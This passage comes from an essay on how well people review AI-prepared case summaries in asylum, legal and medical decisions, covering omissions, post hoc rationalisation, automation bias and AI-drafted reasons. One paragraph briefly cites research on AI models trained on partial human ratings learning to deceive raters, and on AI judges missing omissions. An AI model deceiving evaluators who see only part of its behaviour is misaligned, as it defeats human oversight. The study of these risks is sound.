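The applicant can also provide information, but she never sees the summary, so her objections depend on what the official wrote. The phrase "brief detention" might prompt her to mention the two nights and the beating. If the letter had relied on the dates alone, she would probably have repeated her explanation about the calendar, with no reason to suspect that anything else was missing.

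A distorted summary can also contradict itself. If it contains both "detained briefly" and "released on the third day", the official may copy both phrases into his letter, and the manager may notice. But applicants contradict themselves too, so the manager could easily blame the applicant for the tool's mistake. Readers may also miss the contradiction. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from clinical notes and tested whether AI judges noticed. In one note, they deleted a critical finding from the examination record but left it in the doctor's conclusions. None of the judges flagged the note, although they also had the consultation transcript.

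A reviewer who knew how the tool usually fails might still be unable to tell which summaries were distorted. In the earlier invented example, about 17 in every 100 summaries with no mention of a beating hid one, and a manager who knew that rate still couldn't pick out the 17. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) finds a related problem in training AI models on human ratings. If the raters see only part of what a model does, their ratings can fit several different goals, even when the developers know which part the raters saw.

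Repeated tests are another way to look for distortions. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason. It proves that a service can always do this for a single decision. The service decides on the forbidden ground, then finds a lawful rule that would give the same answer for this person and presents that rule as its explanation. Unlike the bouncer, the asylum official doesn't lie, but someone with only one explanation faces the same difficulty in both cases. The traditional test is to send several people who differ only in skin colour and see whether the bouncer treats them differently. Input review can test summaries in the same way, but it may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer who only collected several explanations had a low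 chance of catching the service in practical settings.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how much confidence a passed review should give. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 summaries, and 100 of them are distorted. A manager who reads only the decisions and reasons flags 6 percent of the distorted cases and 5 percent of the sound ones. The extra percentage point allows for faint traces of distortion in the letters. He therefore passes 94 distorted cases and 855 sound ones:

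P(distorted | pass) = 94 / (94 + 855) ≈ 9.9 percent.

Before he read the letter, the probability was 10 percent. A second reviewer has the source files and flags 60 percent of the distorted cases, along with the same 5 percent of sound ones. She passes 40 distorted cases and 855 sound ones:

P(distorted | pass) = 40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5 percent.

Their flags differ even more in how strongly they indicate distortion. A flag from the manager raises the probability of distortion to about 12 percent, while one from the second reviewer raises it to 57 percent. Measured by mutual information, the manager's verdicts remove about 0.03 percent of the uncertainty about which summaries are distorted, and the second reviewer's remove about 28 percent.

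Adding more managers wouldn't close the gap, because it would take about 82 independent passes from reviewers like the manager to equal one from the reviewer with the files, and people reading the same letter are not independent. The manager passes 94.9 percent of cases and the reviewer with the files passes 89.5 percent, so a department that published only its pass rate would have a reason to prefer the weaker check.

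The assumed detection rate of 60 percent may be too high. One of the better methods that Fox and colleagues tested detected an omission in 36.9 percent of the clinical notes that had one and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes. At those rates, a pass would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

### What each kind of review could detect

A reviewer's ability to find a distortion depends largely on whether it leaves something to check. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of legal AI, Williams (2026) notes that a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation but must redo the research to find an authority the tool missed.

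A reviewer who has the source can still miss errors. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI judge the full transcript and measured how often each scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical sound one, where guessing would give 0.5. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Even easily checked errors can be missed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed the precedents nor the trial court noticed that they did not exist, and the court relied on them in its order.

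The table therefore shows what a diligent reviewer could find in principle if the record contains the source file but not the summary or flag. If the record also contains those, the reviewer can carry out the checks in the last column too.

| Distortion | Reasons-only review | Record review | Input review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No, unless the gap makes the letter incoherent | Yes, if the reviewer reads the missing passage; cannot tell whether the tool or the official left it out | Yes, by listing the facts in the file and looking for each one in the summary |
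| Changed tone | No; the wording could be the official's own | Partly, where the letter is harsher or milder than the file | Yes, by comparing the wording |
| Order and emphasis | No | Rarely, since the official may have weighed the same facts differently for his own reasons | Comparison shows the order; only a test on decisions shows whether it mattered |
| Lost qualification | No | Yes, if the official repeats the unqualified claim | Yes, by tracing the claim to its source |
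| Invented detail | Only if it is implausible or conflicts with the rest of the letter | Yes, if the official mentions it | Yes, even if the official does not mention it |
| Ranking or flag | No | Not from one file, which the tool has left unchanged | Yes, by changing the flag or rank and comparing decisions on the same files |

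## Do people know, and report, what moved them?

The asylum official in the invented case refused the claim because of the two dates and the brief detention, and those are the reasons he gave. But people sometimes give reasons, composed after a choice, that do not describe what produced it. This is called post hoc rationalisation, and the person doing it may be quite sincere. An official who does this presents a reviewer with a different problem from one who reasons carefully from a bad summary.

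### Stockings, faces and job candidates

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it.

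Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice. The feel of the fabric is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on the table is not. On this account, people often give the right answer because the plausible cause is often the real one. An official explaining a refusal will name the conflicting dates, which may well be why he refused, but he is unlikely to add that he read about them first.

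Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what a researcher expects, could account for their data. It also objected to one of their main kinds of evidence, that outsiders who knew an experiment only from a description often named the same causes as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson took this agreement as a sign that the participants were guessing too, but the two groups could also agree because the participants knew their reasons and the outsiders guessed correctly.

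The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known defence of verbal reports, in a 1980 article and a later book. They thought reports could be reliable when people say aloud what they are attending to during a task, and much less so when people explain afterwards why they did something. Their disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson seems smaller than it appears in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, an article on introspection that treats the two pairs of psychologists as opposite poles and quotes Ericsson and Simon's wish that verbal reports "reassume their position as a rich source of data". Nisbett and Wilson mostly doubted reports of causes, while Ericsson and Simon mostly defended reports of what was in someone's mind at the time. A refusal letter contains both kinds of report, since "She gave two dates" reports something the official noticed and "I refused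 because of the dates" is a claim about cause.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to give reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected seconds earlier.

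Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. A year later, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. In the photograph experiment, the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence. The British Psychological Society highlighted this result in its report, and it is the most uncomfortable one for a reviewer. It means a manager can't treat detail and confidence in a letter as a sign that its reasons are real. But people were easy to fool in this task, because nothing depended on the answer and most people would struggle to say why they like a face. An official would presumably notice if someone handed him a letter granting a claim he had refused.

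Hiring is closer to official work, because the person choosing usually has several respectable criteria and some freedom in how to weigh them. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies of hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. In one, participants chose a manager for a construction company from candidates who differed in education and experience. When the man had more education, they tended to choose him and rate education highly. When he had more experience, they gave education less weight. Either criterion is a good reason to hire someone, so a reviewer who saw only one decision and its reasons would have nothing to object to. The preference for men shows only when someone swaps the names and compares the results. Norton and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning makes people look unbiased to themselves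 as well as to others.

### Thirty-two judges and two generals

Judges have more training and practice in giving reasons than most people. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to work on a war-crimes appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied armed group that he knew was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting, and the only question on appeal was whether that crime requires help "specifically directed" at the killings. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed at them, so his character had no bearing on the answer.

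The researchers varied it anyway. Some judges got the case of Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later joined a reconciliation commission. Others got that of Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who told the trial court that his only regret was how few of Serbia's enemies had died. Each judge also got one of two earlier rulings by the same appeals court as a precedent. One included specific direction in its definition of the crime, in a passage about something else, and the other rejected that requirement outright.

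The study's *Online Appendix* prints every judge's vote and reasons, so it is possible to count them:

| What the judge received | Judges | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković, the unsympathetic general | 15 | 13 (87 percent) |
| Horvat, the sympathetic general | 17 | 7 (41 percent) |
| Precedent favouring the defence | 14 | 9 (64 percent) |
| Precedent favouring the prosecution | 18 | 11 (61 percent) |

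The defendant made a difference of 45 percentage points, and the precedent made almost none. Law professors had predicted the reverse when Spamann and Klöhn surveyed them.

The written reasons give the opposite impression. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and ten of those followed it. Of the 11 who discussed the ruling for the prosecution, eight accepted it. Of the nine who discussed the ruling for the defence, seven set it aside, and several of them called it a passing remark that did not bind anyone. Accepting a precedent and setting one aside are both ordinary legal argument. No judge gave the general's character as a ground for the decision. The closest was a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

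If the 45-point gap is right, about eight of the 17 judges in Horvat's case would have voted differently in Vuković's. Nobody could identify those eight, even with all 17 judges' reasons and the full file. The experiment revealed the influence by randomly assigning judges to the two cases, but a reviewer of real cases has no such comparison.

The experiment can't show whether the judges were unaware of their sympathies or chose not to mention them, knowing that they are not supposed to decide on such grounds. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments with Chinese judges that those swayed by improper factors could justify the result with a range of standard legal techniques. Either way, a reviewer has the same difficulty telling whether the stated reasons are complete, but the remedy may differ, since a judge who knows about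 an influence can decide to disclose it.

### How large is the effect?

The 45-point gap is probably far too large. According to the appendix, three of the recorded votes to reverse seem to be slips, because the judges' reasons argue for upholding the conviction. With those votes corrected, 14 of 15 judges upheld Vuković's conviction and nine of 17 upheld Horvat's, a gap of 40 points. Three more judges gave no reasons or wrote only that they had run out of time. Without them, the figures are 13 of 14 and nine of 15, a gap of 33 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, then gives p ≈ 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

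Larger studies point the same way. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the American judges from the original experiment. The gap between the two generals was nine points (p = 0.06). The American judges showed a large gap, so the gap in the other six countries was presumably closer to five or six points. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a car-accident case and found no evidence of a sympathy effect. Katz (2025), however, did find a sympathy effect among 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, and it was smaller when he told them to follow the plain meaning of the law.

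So sympathy sways some judges in some cases, but nobody has established by how much. This uncertainty matters because if sympathy had no effect on a judge, the judge was right to leave it out of the stated reasons.

The seven-country study found stronger evidence for a more mundane influence, the example used to explain the sentencing task. The researchers randomly chose an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a longer one tended to set longer sentences (correlation 0.16, p < 0.01). An official who sees a risk score at the top of a file is in a similar position, though they have some reason to think the number is relevant.

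### Reasons that leave out the law

Judges also leave proper influences out of their stated reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small official selection, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 Chinese judges the same appeal by a general convicted of war crimes, along with one of three precedents. Among judges given a precedent strongly in the general's favour, 60 percent reversed his conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent among those given the two weaker ones. Only 29 percent of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

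The researchers' software also logged which documents each judge had open. Judges spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on the statute, and 68 percent of judges turned to the precedent first. The log is better evidence that judges used the precedent than their stated reasons are, but the evidence that the precedent changed their votes comes from the random assignment.

In the American and Chinese results, whether judges mentioned a source was a poor guide to its influence. Most American judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while most Chinese judges didn't mention one that had a detectable effect on theirs. The samples are small, and across all seven countries the precedent moved decisions by only five or six points. But the Chinese judges were following a rule about what reasons may contain, so limited self-knowledge isn't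 needed to explain their silence. An official could likewise leave an AI summary out of a refusal letter for a reason as simple as a template with no place for it.

### Writing the reasons first

Having to give reasons may still improve the decision. Judges say an opinion "won't write" when they find they can't justify a decision and change their minds. Liu tested this idea on 145 judges in Zhejiang province, and first reported the work in his dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016). In the case he gave them, three men rob a woman and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them by car and hits them, killing one. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond lawful self-defence and, if so, how long her prison sentence should be. Half of them also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which another court would deal with separately.

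| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe (years) | Average sentence, bribe (years) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons, then decide | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute, then decide | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first removed about three quarters of the gap, as did a compulsory one-minute wait. The groups were small, and the effect of writing was significant only at the 10 percent level. In a second case, Liu replaced the bribe with a recent conviction for theft, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The conviction added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. Writing reasons first therefore seems to have reduced the improper influence of the bribe without reducing the legitimate influence of the conviction.

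In the self-defence case, the judges' confidence averaged 64 percent after writing, against 72 percent for those who decided directly. A manager who takes a confident letter as a good sign may therefore be mistaken, and it may even be a bad sign.

Another of Liu's experiments concerned a poor man who injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. Among the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 ordered the full compensation the law required, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave their verdict first. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, tested the same conflict between law and sympathy in four preregistered experiments. According to *Judicial decision making*, a Bar-Ilan University page on Katz's research, written reasons made decisions more formalistic. This is an improvement only if the legal rule should prevail over sympathy. Asking for reasons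 on both sides seems to help less. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested this with 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden and found a small benefit, for the professionals only.

Whether reasons help also depends on who will read them and when the writer finds out. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to a certain kind of audience. That audience is well informed, cares about how they decide, and has opinions they can't guess. People tend to defend decisions they have already made and to tell an audience what they know it wants to hear. A caseworker who settles a claim before writing the letter, and knows that his manager likes refusals, is likely to do both. Publicity alone may do little. Liu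 told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions, and it made no detectable difference.

The benefit also seems to depend on the decision-maker writing the reasons. In the published version of *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) reports that bias grew when judges delegated the reasons to someone else, as many do with their clerks. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a court in Shenzhen that now delegates this work to a language model. The judge reaches an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Reasons written after the initial decision can't have shaped it, although the judge may still change the decision if the draft is unconvincing.

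### An honest report of a wrong picture

In all of these experiments, people encountered what influenced them but left it out of their explanations. The shoppers could see where the stockings lay, and the judges had read about the general's remorse or his hatred. The asylum official never read page 31, so the beating played no part in his thinking, and he would have written the same letter even if he had understood his own reasoning perfectly and reported it honestly.

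The two failures need different remedies. Someone who misreports an influence already has the relevant facts and might do better with more reflection or a procedure such as Liu's, whereas someone with a distorted summary needs the missing facts. If the official had written his reasons first, he would have set out the conflicting dates and the brief detention with more care. Writing them first might have helped by accident, if the word "brief" had made him wonder how long the detention lasted and he had checked the transcript.

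How much of this research applies to AI-prepared material therefore depends on the kind of distortion. It applies most directly to order, tone, flags and rankings, because the official sees these as he works. An official who opens a file marked "credibility risk" is much like a judge with an unsympathetic general. He may cite a real inconsistency and believe that it decided the matter, without realizing that he would have excused it in an unmarked file. Norton and colleagues' hiring studies fit this case well, since most long files offer several acceptable grounds to choose from. The research is less relevant to an omission, a dropped caveat or an invented detail, because the official may know exactly why he decided as he did and still be mistaken about the applicant.

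The effect sizes don't carry over in either case. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we can plausibly learn about judging only from realistic experiments with real judges. For example, in *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024), 31 judges deciding the war-crimes appeal responded to the defendant but not the precedent, while 91 law students did the opposite. Asylum caseworkers are neither judges nor law students, and they decide many similar claims under time pressure, which could make them more consistent or more hurried.

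A single summary can cause both failures. Suppose it opens with the conflicting dates and leaves out the beating, and a manager asks the official whether it affected his decision. If he says the opening line made no difference, his answer is weak evidence, because he is guessing about a cause. If he says he took the words "detained briefly" from the summary without looking them up, he is reporting what he did, which people can do fairly well, and the manager knows which passage to check.

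## Do decision-makers check what the software gives them?

Public bodies that use AI to prepare cases often say the deciding official is the safeguard, because a trained person with access to the file should notice if the summary is wrong. In the hypothetical asylum case, the official looked up the two dates given in the summary in the file and saw that they conflicted, but he did not read as far as page 31.

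### Two kinds of error

Automation bias means relying too much on automated output and giving contrary information too little weight. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong output, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis. It can also cause errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a pilot trusts a warning light that stays dark. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, cites evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with older kinds of automation.

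The official made an error of omission because the interview summary left out the beating. If the summary had included the false sentence "She was released without injury" and he had believed it, he would have made an error of commission. A false statement may prompt an official to check if it conflicts with something he knows or reads elsewhere, but a missing passage gives him nothing to doubt. A pilot knows which faults a warning light covers and can check those by hand, but nobody can list in advance what an interview summary might leave out.

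*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. This explanation, rather than laziness or gullibility, fits the asylum official, who had limited time and spent it where the summary suggested there was something to find.

### How often do professionals follow wrong advice?

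Most of the experiments test errors of commission, and many of the best involve doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 percent. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The biased predictions lowered accuracy even though the clinicians had the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays in front of them throughout.

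About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with these explanations and 11.3 points without them. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a smaller trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did, NEJM Clinician reports. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference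 of 14 points. If the scores average all six cases and the errors did no harm in the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

However, the comparison group received good advice, and nobody worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore exist because good advice helped the comparison group, not because the errors harmed the other physicians. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how the clinicians did alone.

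In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer.

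The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians kept their correct answers. Physicians who thought that at least one citation supported the wrong AI answer abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see the citations as supporting the AI. Still, looking at the citations did not reliably keep physicians from abandoning correct answers, perhaps because the software had chosen which passages they saw.

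Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted its errors 10 percent of the time. Similarly, the 17 abandoned answers in the dermatology study are only 2.3 percent of all decisions in that study.

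A department needs the error rate across all cases to know how many of its decisions go wrong, but to judge whether the human is a safeguard, it needs to know how often people catch the software's errors. A more accurate tool will reduce the overall error rate, but people could catch a smaller share of the software's errors if they stop checking something that is nearly always right.

### Do civil servants defer to algorithms?

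People don't always follow software's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

In 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that were closer to government work. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345, all civil servants. In all three, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

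The researchers took this as evidence against automation bias, which they defined as extra deference to a machine. It shows that people treat advice from both sources alike, but not that they resist bad advice. An official who trusts an AI summary as much as a colleague's notes will still miss page 31 of the transcript if he trusts his colleagues enough not to open it.

Participants in the second experiment were also more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm a national issue, and the researchers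 suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons.

Selective adherence would weaken human checking in a way that an average error rate does not show. Officials who check a summary only when it surprises them will tend to miss distortions that match their expectations. If the asylum official already thought that applicants from a certain country often invented their stories, he would have little reason to look for an innocent explanation for the two conflicting dates.

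### Does anyone open the file?

The doctors and civil servants in these experiments received a diagnosis or a prediction, which they could accept or reject, but an interview summary may contain no recommendation. A direct test would give professionals an AI summary with a known gap, let them open the full file, ask them for a decision, and record whether they found the missing passage. No published experiment appears to have done this.

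Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) come nearest to answering this question in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients they had only the full record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 percent of the questions. Their accuracy was 88.0 percent when they used the summary and 86.4 percent when they used only the record.

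This result is encouraging, but the questions made omissions easier to notice. A physician who had to give a patient's target weight and didn't find it in the summary knew what to look for in the record. The asylum official had no list of questions that asked about injuries in custody. Reliance on the summary alone ranged from 82.7 percent for heart procedures to 27.6 percent for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. The physicians also answered factual questions and did not have to make a decision.

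The study offers some evidence on the doubt raised in the Open Rights Group's legal opinion, that summaries can't save much time if officials also read the whole file. The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with a summary and 10.30 without, which was not a significant difference. They did finish faster when they answered more of the questions from the summary. With only eight people, the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the time saved came from not opening the record.

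Studies outside medicine also suggest that a ready-made explanation discourages people from opening the source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, 83 percent of participants without an AI explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in two groups that had one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that chatbot users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time. The 30 participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) clicked on an average of 3.83 search results with AI summaries and 4.67 without, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be chance.

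None of these people had a legal duty to read the evidence, and an official who has one will probably open more of it. But officials may have very little time. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about four minutes per case checking whether a court can rule against a defendant who has not responded.

Even people who open the source can miss what the summary left out. For *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the medical source texts and marked important sentences that were missing. Unaided, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions in the researchers' reference labels. The clinicians were co-authors of the study and knew they were looking for omissions, so a busy official might well find fewer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing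 information is harder to detect than invented information.

A rough calculation shows how the two difficulties combine. The physicians in the heart-failure study looked beyond the summary for 30.5 percent of questions. If officials opened the file that often, and then found omissions as often as the three clinicians did, the share they caught would be

0.305 × 0.504 ≈ 15 percent.

The figures come from different tasks, so the result is only an illustration. But on these assumptions, officials would still miss about half of the omissions even if a rule made every one of them read the whole file.

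### What reduces over-reliance?

Making the output easier to check should help. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that let readers unfold citations inside an AI answer. Readers opened the source papers more often than with an ordinary chat tool, where the median was two papers. The physicians in the heart-failure study asked for a similar feature, with references that appeared when they hovered over a sentence, so that they wouldn't have to scroll to the end of the summary.

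In the asylum case, links of this kind would have helped with one omission but perhaps not the other. A link from "detained briefly" would have taken the official to page 31, where the applicant also describes the beating. Links from the two dates would have taken him to where the dates appear, but the calendar explanation came a few pages later. Since links start from what is in the summary, they reveal an omission only if the missing passage is near a linked one.

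*CARE* tested a tool that flags sentences in the source that are missing from the summary. The share of omissions found rose from 50.4 to 79.0 percent, counting both the tool's flags and the clinicians' own marks. The clinicians' own detection improved by 9.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Only 17.7 percent of the flags matched the reference labels, which means more than four false alarms for each real omission. But the clinicians independently marked about half of the flagged sentences as important, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been worth reading.

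Another approach is to have people decide before they see the output. This gives them their own answer to compare with the software's, but they may not keep to it. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and when the AI was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. Since none of them saw the AI's answer first, the study can't show how much worse they might have done in that order. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better in both cases than with conventional resources, but this doesn't show which order made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

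*First Impressions* is still the clearest evidence on reading order. In that study, a negative summary had more than twice the effect when people read it before the reviews. A department could easily apply this to a risk flag by hiding the flag until the official had recorded a provisional view. With an interview summary, the official would have to read the whole transcript first, which would remove most of the reason for having a summary.

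The evidence that explanations and training help is weaker. The explanations that Jabbour and colleagues tested recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A drill that contained only false statements would miss the error that the asylum official made, so some of the test summaries would have to leave out something important.

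Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated, but that the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Researchers have had little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, so nobody can yet say how often officials miss distortions in real cases.

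### When software also drafts the reasons

The asylum official wrote his own letter, but Nevada's employment department planned to have AI do much of the writing as well, in appeals over unemployment benefits. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, describes a tool built on a Google AI service that would take the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply the analysis. The department expected the tool to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

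Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, worries that referees, the officials who decide these appeals, will try to raise their measured productivity by rubber-stamping plausible reasons. He argues that a legal opinion should reflect real engagement with the case, not merely transmit information. When a referee writes a ruling from scratch, the text is some evidence that they thought about the facts it discusses. A draft from the tool discusses those facts whether or not the referee thought about them.

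An invented example shows how little a signature might reveal. Suppose referees consider half of their cases carefully and skim the rest. When they are careful, they sign 90 percent of drafts unchanged, because the tool is usually right. When they skim, they sign them all. The chance that a referee considered a case carefully, given an unchanged draft, is then

P(careful | unchanged) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent.

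Before anyone looked at the ruling, the chance that the referee had thought about the case was 50 percent. An edited draft would be good evidence of thought, but in this example referees edit only 5 percent of drafts. Referees will make fewer edits when the tool is more accurate, so a reviewer can learn less from an unchanged draft.

The department says the referee still decides. Under the plan, at least one referee reviews every recommendation and either signs it or, if they disagree, revises it. The department then investigates the discrepancy, which could help it find faults in the tool. A referee who also held the hearing would remember the witnesses when reviewing the draft, whereas the asylum official never met the applicant. The tool works from the full transcript, so its draft might mention evidence that a tired referee would forget. People waiting for unemployment benefits also have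 good reason to want a quick ruling. Pasquale himself cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way to get good enough decisions at a tolerable cost.

In five minutes, a referee reading 250 words a minute could read about 1,250 words, which might cover the draft but not the transcript of a long hearing. They would have to rely on memory to notice that the draft had left something out. Disagreeing with the draft would also take more work than signing it, as reportedly happens with the Home Office's IPIC tool. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this extra work makes corrections less likely.

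Decision-makers can sign AI-drafted documents even when the errors are visible. Pasquale cites the orders of two US federal judges whose staff had used generative AI for drafting. The orders misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case. Experts quoted in press reports on the Nevada tool warned that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a factual error that a referee signed without noticing could survive an appeal.

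Referees who had a tool write their reasons would also lose the chance to test a decision by trying to justify it themselves. They would seldom find that an opinion "won't write", because the tool can produce fluent reasons for either result. In Liu's experiments, bias grew when judges delegated the writing of their reasons.

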